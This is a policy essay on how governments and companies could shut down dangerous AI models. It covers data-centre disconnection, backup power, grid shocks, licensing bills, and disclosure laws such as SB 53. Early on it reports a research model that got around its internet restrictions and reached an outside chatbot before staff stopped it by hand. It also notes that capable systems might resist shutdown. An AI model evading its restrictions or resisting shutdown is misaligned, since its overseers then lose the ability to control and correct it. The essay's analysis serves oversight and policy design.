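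Control Room's maximum delay of 35 seconds starts only when the stop instruction arrives, and people can take much longer to give one. In September, one of OpenAI's research models got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

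Control Room should fix the automatic stop, but it can't resolve disagreements about whether to use it, though a deadline might. In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The September run lasted about five times that long, so the company needs to practise following its rule. The monitoring that produces these alerts also needs extra computing power, equal to roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitors.

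Control Room covers only research, but a government order would more likely concern a public model. OpenAI has separate tools for taking down public models, which run on more centralised systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, as a further safeguard in research, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A late stop should therefore do less harm than it did in July.

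### When the developer can't stop the model

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from Brown University, describes a case in which an AI developer cannot switch off an agent built on its model. The developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building that rents space and power to many companies. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the machines it runs on. The agent then breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals.

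If the firm won't act, the data-centre operator can still switch off its machines. But the operator might break its contract with a customer by acting on a phone call alone, and it would want to be sure which machines to stop. A court order would protect the operator. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route when companies don't act voluntarily, although getting an order takes time. An emergency order might take a day instead of weeks, provided the government already knows which building to name.

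Finding where a model is running may be the slow part of carrying out a shutdown order. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so a model could be running at many sites too small to have trained it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes tracking AI hardware and putting controls in data centres, including switches on the chips and limits on the connections between them. These measures might work well, but only if they were in place before the emergency.

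Electricity regulation may provide a partial register of sites. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has drafted rules to register the owners and operators of computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at high voltage. The rules are meant to protect the grid, but officials could also use the register to find out whom to call about a large data centre. It wouldn't list the models running there, and it would leave out smaller sites.

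Officials could also try to isolate the site by cutting its network connections. The machines would keep running, but the model couldn't reach anything outside. A large data centre may connect through several carriers and internet exchanges, and officials would have to get all of them to act. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested or both. In a shared building, the other tenants would lose their connections too.

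A capable system might itself resist shutdown, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop one designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully get a utility to disconnect a dangerous data centre quickly, even though utilities disconnect customers who don't pay their bills. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules don't anticipate an industrial site that needs urgent disconnection because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but perhaps too late.

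The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it uses them to keep the power on. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used powers meant for wars and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. During this summer's heat, the Energy Department also let grid operators push data centres onto their own backup generators. By July, it had given PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, six such authorisations since May (Spotlight PA, 2026). These orders free electricity for homes, but the data centres' computers keep running.

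Some rules and proposals go further. Texas lawmakers have ordered standards for disconnecting large users in power emergencies, according to Value the Markets' *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy*. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities reserve the right to cut a data centre's power as a condition of approving its energy supply. Both are meant for electricity shortages. A state could cheaply add AI emergencies to such a condition before the data centre is built, which would remove some of the legal doubt.

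Cutting a data centre's grid connection wouldn't remove its backup power, which is designed for exactly that kind of failure. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. According to NERC's *Incident Review* of a July 2024 incident in Virginia, batteries take over instantly when the grid supply falters and last long enough for a generator to start. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

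After a fire at a Virginia substation in summer 2025, data centres ran on backup power for several days, according to the state's environment department, which Gottlieb cites in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. Other sites may barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to generate most of their own electricity. A much smaller off-grid site in Virginia switched to diesel generators when it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July.

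Stopping the machines would therefore also mean turning off the generators, which normally requires the data-centre operator's help. An operator willing to help could switch off the right machines and leave the building's power on. Grid disconnection is mainly useful against an operator who refuses, because officials could then block fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out. Colgan and colleagues reasonably call it "at best a weak backstop". They think disconnection matters most for a moderately dangerous system at a known site, since in a national catastrophe officials might disregard the legal obstacles. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

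### Copies that nobody can recall

An order to the developer would not disable copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer has no account to block and usually doesn't know who has a copy. It could take down its download page, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model, but the copies on other people's machines would still work. Officials would have to find each one, and many would be abroad. Stolen copies of a closed model would create the same problem.

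A shutdown power would therefore have done little against the attacks that British officials reported in November, which often relied on open models. It is more useful against a new closed model, such as those in the June and July incidents, because one company can still withdraw it. But other developers may later publish open models with similar abilities, so a shutdown might only delay attacks. Utilities should use the delay to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

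### What else would stop?

A model shutdown also affects people who had nothing to do with the incident. Companies had a brief disruption of this kind on 11 December 2024, when a faulty internal change at OpenAI left all of its services badly degraded or unavailable. The last service took more than four hours to recover. Many users could wait until the next morning, but waiting overnight would not have helped during the 18 days of the Fable restrictions.

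The harm from shutting down a model depends on what each user relies on it for. A hospital that uses it to write up consultations can go back to typing, though queues would be longer and doctors more tired. If the hospital uses it to decide which scans a specialist should see first, an urgent case could be left waiting. A law firm might lose a week's work, while a waterworks whose AI controller depends on the model would need its fallback within minutes.

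Small organisations are probably at greater risk. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that small organisations are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models, whereas large companies can afford a wider range. The problem may also grow. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace workers in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in. They also note that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications, which increasingly depend on AI. A power company that needs a cloud model to restore electricity could therefore be unable to do so if the model's data centre relies on that same electricity.

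These costs are a reason to start with narrow measures, but a weaker argument against having any shutdown power, because a model can also fail without a shutdown order, as OpenAI's did.

### The shock to the grid

Large data centres can also disrupt a power grid if they suddenly stop drawing power. Generators then produce more than customers use, which raises the frequency of the current above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

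At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, causing six brief faults in 82 seconds. Many of the data centres nearby had controls that count disturbances and switch to backup power after three in a minute. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, left the grid. About 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations each lost between 2 and 85 megawatts, according to NERC's slides on the incident in Bauer (2025), *Data Center Event*.

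The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, according to NERC. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports it. Neither change endangered the grid, but NERC was concerned because engineers had long planned for the sudden loss of power stations and not for such a large loss of customers. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours because data-centre staff had to reconnect it by hand.

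PJM had its largest such event so far on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid after another line fault in Virginia. The first data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. Demand across PJM's region fell by almost 4% in about a minute, and the frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the rules allow, and there was again no blackout.

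In both events the computers kept running on backup power, but the grid lost their demand as if someone had switched them off. Closing one data centre would be a much smaller shock than either event, though closing a whole cluster could be a larger one. Data centres in and around Loudoun County, Virginia, can draw up to about 4,250 megawatts, according to Wharton's joint presentation with the local utility, Dominion, so cutting them all off at a busy time could exceed the record set in July.

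If a developer withdraws a model, the chips running it will use less electricity, but the drop may be spread over several regions, and other models may soon use the same chips. Power use also doesn't have to fall as soon as the model's output stops. After warning the grid operator, data center operators could run meaningless calculations on the chips for a few minutes and reduce that work in stages. They should also restore the load gradually, because NERC warns that a large amount of demand returning at once can unbalance the grid too.

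Data centres are not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards. In July federal energy regulators told NERC to submit the first standards for them by 31 December 2026. Rules on which voltage disturbances data centres must withstand without disconnecting from the grid are due in 2027. Those rules will deal mainly with accidental disconnections, so a shutdown law should separately require developers and grid operators to agree on how quickly data centres can safely disconnect on purpose.

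### A fallback for users

A user first needs to know what depends on the model. Guccione recommends listing the AI used in important processes, the companies that supply it, and the data and systems connected to it. This list is hard to compile because a hospital, for example, may buy scheduling software without realising that a frontier model runs inside it. The hospital would have to ask its software suppliers which models their products use and what would still work without those models.

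Then the hospital can decide how long each process could stop. Drafting letters can wait a week, but urgent scans must be sorted within the hour. For the urgent work, the hospital needs enough staff on duty who know the old procedure. Keeping those staff is expensive, though probably less so than trying to hire and train them after a shutdown.

Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio advises against relying on one supplier where possible. But products from different companies may use the same model, in which case they would fail together. If a popular model were shut down, its customers would also turn to the same rivals at the same time. A hospital counting on a second supplier should therefore reserve capacity in advance. It should also test its work on the second model beforehand, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

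Some users could keep an open-weight model on their own computers as a backup. It might be less capable than the model they normally use, but nobody could withdraw it remotely, which is also why open copies are hard to stop. The user would need suitable hardware and someone to keep the system secure, and a small clinic or waterworks may not have either.

Contracts can also help. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says that some companies already ask suppliers for the ability to stop an AI product, because they can't directly control a model running on someone else's machines. They should also ask for a warning before the supplier or the government stops it, and for temporary access to an earlier version if that version is safe.

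None of this is reliable until the user has tried it. A hospital could turn off the model in one department for a day, with extra staff standing by, and see which tasks fall behind. The trial should include the return to normal service, because a department that has kept its notes on paper has to enter them all before doctors can trust its records again.

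## Which companies should carry which duties, and should any need a licence?

Microsoft's third point would base each company's duties on its role in the technology. Existing law would govern most applications. Developers of the most powerful models, and the data centres that run them, would need licences from a new agency. No American law requires either licence. Of three bills now in Congress, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.

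A licence for frontier models would do less to protect power grids and waterworks than its supporters suggest, because many AI systems that control such infrastructure don't need one of these models.

### Microsoft's three layers

Using an AI application would not excuse a company for breaking the law, so Microsoft mostly wants regulators and courts to learn enough about AI to enforce existing laws.

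A licence for a powerful model would cover its training as well as its release. The developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities, have outside experts test the model and pass several checkpoints. The remaining risks would determine how widely the developer could offer the model. It would also have to keep monitoring the model after release.

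A data-centre operator would have to show good cybersecurity, physical security and safety design to get its own licence. It would protect model weights from theft, share warnings about attacks with the developer and the regulator, and be ready to step in if a safety brake at a power company failed. Microsoft calls data centres an effective control point, and they are easier to find than a file of weights.

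It is sensible to make each company answer for what it can see and change. But the mandatory safety brake in Microsoft's second point would be a new law about an application, which is an exception to its claim that applications need little new law. The layers also overlap in practice, because Microsoft sells applications, hosts OpenAI's models and runs the data centres. Under its plan, one company could end up checking itself at every level, so a regulator would need outside assessors for those checks.

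### Who answers for an AI dispatcher?

Suppose a regional grid operator buys software that decides every five minutes how much each power station should generate. A software company built it on a frontier model, which the model's developer runs in a cloud company's data centre. One hot evening, the software overestimates how much power a line can carry. The line trips, neighbouring lines overload and a city loses power.

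The grid operator should be held responsible first. NERC's reliability standards already require it to keep power flows within safe limits and to have certified people in the control room, and federal regulators can fine it more than $1 million a day for each violation. The standards still apply when software makes the decision. The grid operator also chose to connect the dispatcher, and it is the only company of the four that can keep the old dispatch program ready as a fallback.

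The software company should be responsible for how it adapted the model to the grid. It may have supplied out-of-date line ratings, or set no limit on how far one command could change a station's output. Microsoft's plan treats this company and the grid operator as one layer, though they know different things. American law mostly leaves the division of responsibility between them to their contract, and courts haven't settled when software counts as a product under product liability law.

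The model's developer would bear much of the blame if it replaced the model without telling anyone, or if it knew from its tests that the model was bad at electrical calculations and didn't disclose it. The cloud company would be at fault if an intruder had altered the weights, or if it ignored a request to cut the dispatcher off. A real blackout might involve several of these failures. Investigators would need to know which commands the dispatcher gave, which version of the model produced them and who had access to it, so the law should require each company to keep those records.

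| Company | What it is best placed to check | Duty under Microsoft's plan | American law now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Whether the dispatcher and its fallback work on this grid | Test the system and its brake regularly | Reliability standards, not specific to AI |
| Software company | Whether the model and the control software work together | Build in a brake | Mostly its contract |
| Model developer | How it trained, tested and changed the model | Licence | State disclosure rules for the largest developers |
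| Cloud company | Who rents its chips, and whether the weights are secure | Licence | Export controls |

The dispatcher might not use a frontier model. A small model trained on years of data from the same grid could do the job better with a tiny fraction of the compute. Its developer would need no licence, however dangerous the model's mistakes, so only the duties on the application would protect the city.

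A law about frontier models could fail to cover this blackout even if a frontier model caused it. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An unintentional miscalculation about a power line is none of these. That limit is reasonable for a bill about frontier models, but it means infrastructure needs a separate law.

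### Know your cloud, customer and content

Banks must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments. Microsoft proposed a version of this rule for AI called KY3C, which stands for know your cloud, your customers and your content. Developers would have to train and run powerful models only in licensed data centres. For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with the customer would have to know who that customer is. The public would be able to recognise AI-generated content by its labels.

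In the dispatcher's case, the cloud company would know that a power grid depended on some of its chips. Anyone ordering a shutdown would need that information.

The United States came close to adopting the customer part. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreigners who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024 and took comments until April, but doesn't seem to have issued a final version. Trump's revocation of the Biden order removed the main basis for the training reports, but the 2021 order on identity checks survived. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have made operators of large computing clusters identify their biggest customers.

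Export controls now serve some of the same purpose. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in countries including China. An operator may also need a licence to serve a Chinese company with chips it already has, so it has to find out who its large customers are. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require a licence for remote use of controlled chips if it found a serious security risk. These measures are aimed at foreign rivals and don't require an American cloud company to check on an American customer.

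The banking rule has a discouraging record. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. But frontier training should be much easier to notice than dirty money. An advanced chip of 2023 might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. A customer would have to rent 30,000 of these chips for more than three months. The customer could split the work between cloud companies, which is a good reason to have them all report to one regulator.

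The rule would do much less about people who only run a model, because running one can take just a few chips. Some of the attackers British officials described in November had bought access from illicit resellers, so a developer that checked its customers' identities might have identified only the resellers.

### Europe's duties without licences

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility roughly as Microsoft does, between AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. A developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents for regulators and give the companies that build on it the information they need. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It doesn't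 need permission to release the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to the same maximum as suppliers of high-risk systems.

If the dispatcher counts as a safety component, the EU's AI Act would give the software company the duties of a supplier and the grid operator those of a deployer. The model's developer would have to tell the software company what the model can and can't do. If the grid operator had instead taken a general-purpose chatbot and set it to dispatch power on its own, the operator would take on the supplier's duties. This is fair, because nobody else may know about the new use. The Act puts no separate duty on data centres, although EU cybersecurity law covers them.

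The disadvantage is that a developer can release a model first and argue with the Commission afterwards, when thousands of companies may already have built products on it.

China comes closer to a licensing system. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The checks focus on political content, so China's system is poor evidence that licensing makes AI safer.

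### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. The MONITOR Act would keep a model unreleased until the government approves it, so a slow regulator would cost the developer money, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the developer go ahead unless the government steps in, so the public would bear the risk of delay.

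Schiff argues that rules should be binding because companies can't hold back alone. In October he blamed the profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a licence requirement would make its American rivals wait too. Schiff's bill would have independent organisations evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models.

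The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the July version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". In that version, every covered developer would publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Larger developers would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. The largest would have to keep a government-licensed independent assessor to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

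The July version defined "good enough" too loosely. Precautions would pass if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If a developer expected its model to add hundreds of billions of dollars to the economy, an assessor could approve a substantial chance of disaster under that definition. Aviation and nuclear regulators usually use limits on the risk itself, and an AI law could do the same.

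Representative Lori Trahan's November outline would give the assessors more power. They would work on site with access to internal models and staff, Kasanmascheff reports. Developers would choose their own assessors at first, and Commerce would start assigning them once enough were available. If a company failed to fix a problem an assessor found, Commerce could, after a hearing, order the company to act.

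When developers choose their own assessors, an assessor who wants a developer's business next year has a conflict of interest. A similar conflict arose when American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators later criticised the arrangement. Congress should therefore set a deadline for Commerce to take over assigning assessors.

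Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model, which a rule about release alone wouldn't have covered. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, could also require limits on how quickly a company's models improve. Most of this would begin only after 18 months.

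The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. After the blackout, the city's shops and hospitals might have a claim against the model's developer. That would give the developer a strong reason to test its model, or to forbid customers from connecting it to a grid. But if the grid operator had removed the brake to save money, making the developer pay for everything would reward the operator, which was best able to prevent the accident. Congress should therefore let courts divide the cost between the two companies.

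| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, November outline | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators |
| Before release | Government must approve | No approval needed | Must meet federal standards |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Republican sponsor | None | None so far | One |

None of these is close to becoming law. Separate Senate talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

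### Which models should a law cover?

Compute is the most common test. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26 operations, and so did the Utah bill that the White House opposed.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. To match the abilities of a model that took 10^26 operations, a developer would later need:

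compute needed = 10^26 ÷ 6^(years since the original model)

The cost falls too. The figures below use an assumed constant rental price of $2 an hour for the chips described above.

| Time since the original model | Operations for the same abilities | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | $140 million |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 18 months | 6.8 × 10^24 | $9 million |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million |

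At that rate, a model as capable as the original would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 months. If a law used that threshold to cover a fixed level of ability and took 18 months to start, it would already be out of date when it took effect.

Some frontier models already fall below the American threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. A regulator therefore can't rely on outside estimates to determine which models exceed the threshold, and would need records from the developer and its data centres.

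Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, one training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a "frontier developer". But the company must publish a report on a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold, so it might not have to report on a later model that is more capable but was trained more efficiently. The regulator could raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them. Raising them might spare companies that pose little risk, but given Kaplan's figures, the regulator will more urgently need the power to lower them.

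But if legislators lowered the threshold sixfold every year, within two years it would cover training runs that cost about $4 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. Legislators therefore have to choose between covering whichever models are most capable at the time and covering every model that can do a particular dangerous thing. The second option would eventually require many developers to get a licence.

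The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets its thresholds in money, at $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the cost threshold is slightly stricter than the FRONTIER Act's at first. It loosens as chips get cheaper, because the same training run then costs less.

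A revenue test is easy to check and protects start-ups, but it also exempts a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. The July FRONTIER Act required a company to have an independent assessor only if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion and earned $1 billion would not have needed one. The November outline sets the threshold at $5 billion of development spending over three years, and Kasanmascheff mentions no revenue test. This is a clear improvement, because spending is a better guide than sales to who can build the next frontier model. A spending test would still miss a small team that spent a few thousand dollars making an open-weight model more dangerous.

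Microsoft wanted to replace compute as the trigger for a licence with a test of capability, which is what matters. But nobody can test a model before training it, so a developer wouldn't know in time whether it needed permission to train. Tests also miss things, and Microsoft admitted in its blueprint that it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only after releasing it to some users. Oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful, says Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

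A better law would use different tests for different decisions. Spending could determine which companies must register and accept assessors. The assessors would then test each company's strongest models, however little compute was used to train them, and a model with dangerous abilities would need approval before release. A compute threshold could catch newcomers, provided the regulator reviewed it every year and could raise or lower it.

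None of this would help with the grid's own small dispatcher model. For infrastructure, the right test is what the AI controls and how much harm a wrong command could do.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Several prominent AI researchers accused the supporters of licensing of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in the Financial Times. Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time, so it also had a commercial interest in the argument.

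In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that the cost of training a given model would fall until licensing could no longer stop the model from spreading. In the meantime, they argued, licensing would leave the market to a few companies. If most applications then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them.

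Their prediction about cost has held up well, as the table above suggests. This is a strong reason not to expect a licence to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently. But a delay of a year or two still helps if infrastructure operators use it to fix their weaknesses.

Supporters reply that their bills would leave small companies alone. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who backed the July FRONTIER Act, said it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Capitol Releases. A company that spends $5 billion on AI in three years can afford an assessor, so this answers the complaint about cost fairly well, but not the worry that data-centre licences would push small utilities to rent from giants such as Microsoft. Exempting equipment that a utility runs on its own site, with a tested brake, would reduce that pressure.

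China's regulators had registered 302 AI services by the end of 2024, which is slight evidence that prior approval doesn't always close a market. But an approval that concentrates on political content may be much easier for a small company to get than one based on months of safety tests.

President Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint. In September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Whether a licence bankrupted the leading companies or protected them from competition would depend on details such as the fees, the deadlines for a decision and whether newcomers faced the same tests as established companies.

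Open-weight developers have a better case. Under Microsoft's plan, a developer would have to run a licensed model only in licensed data centres and monitor it after release. A developer that publishes its weights can do neither. The plan would therefore effectively ban the open release of models above the threshold, though Microsoft doesn't say so. Microsoft replies that it means to regulate only a small number of very advanced models.

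A ban on open release might be justified for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, since nobody can recall the copies, but it would be hard to justify banning a model's release just because its training used a lot of compute. A fairer rule would let a developer publish the weights once independent tests, including tests in which experts removed the model's safeguards, found no serious danger. An American rule would not stop users from downloading models that foreign developers publish.

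Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only an outline, would address the power of large companies directly. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, modelled on the oversight of national banks. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Microsoft would presumably have to choose between them, which would at least stop one company from checking itself at every layer.

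The outline is weaker as a safety measure. It doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can tell whether a utility that builds its own dispatcher would need a charter. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, with renewal every ten years. After the dispute over Fable in June, a majority could plausibly refuse a charter to a company it disliked.

Companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that a June draft of the House legislation "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A modest federal rule that cancelled stricter state laws could benefit a large developer more than a licence that kept out a few rivals.

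### Do Microsoft and OpenAI still want licences?

OpenAI has changed its position on licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested licensing to the Senate, but two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, published in June 2026. The blueprint's three main proposals don't include a licence; they are to turn recent state laws into a federal law that overrides the states, strengthen CAISI's testing, and prepare the country for biological attacks and cyberattacks.

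Microsoft doesn't seem to have withdrawn its 2023 proposal, but hasn't visibly campaigned for it lately. Its licensing plan is therefore best read as a record of what the company wanted in 2023.

Anthropic now goes further in public than either of them. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety tests, government authority to block models that fail them, and nearly the same access for evaluators as employees have. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline is more detailed and has more explicit limits than the proposals of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Critics in the same article thought the outline too weak, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people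 to control.

OpenAI's reversal weakens the accusation that it supported licensing to shut out competitors, since by 2025 it had many more competitors and opposed prior approval anyway. It may have concluded that a licence would slow its own releases more than its competitors'. Either way, legislators shouldn't count on companies to keep supporting a duty once it is likely to apply to them.

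## What must AI companies disclose, and who should get access?

California law now requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans, and both California and the European Union require them to report some serious incidents. New York will add similar duties in January 2027. These laws mostly concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. A town would learn very little from them about the AI that doses its drinking water, and the United States has no public register where residents could look it up.

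### Reports by developers

Microsoft published the first of its promised annual reports in May 2024 and another in June 2025. It hoped other companies would do the same, so readers could follow the whole industry's progress. But companies that report voluntarily decide what to leave out.

California made some reporting mandatory with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It omits several of SB 1047's stricter requirements, including yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since said that his company argued for a stronger version.

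California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). With each new model, the developer must publish a short report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. If a waterworks runs its chlorine system on a frontier model, its staff could check the report to see whether the developer forbids using the model to control equipment, provided they know which model the system uses.

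Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. They must say how far outsiders took part in those assessments, but they don't have to involve any. Every three months or so, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

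SB 53 is most useful for making a large developer's own promises enforceable. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks. A $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

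Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main safety policy. Calvin said the compliance document had no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended having a separate document as necessary for flexibility. A company may reasonably want room to change its methods as it learns, but a regulator can only enforce what the compliance document contains. SB 53 also lets a developer change that document if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

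Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models send their detailed risk reports to the Commission's AI Office. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, they publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

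| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Developers covered | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
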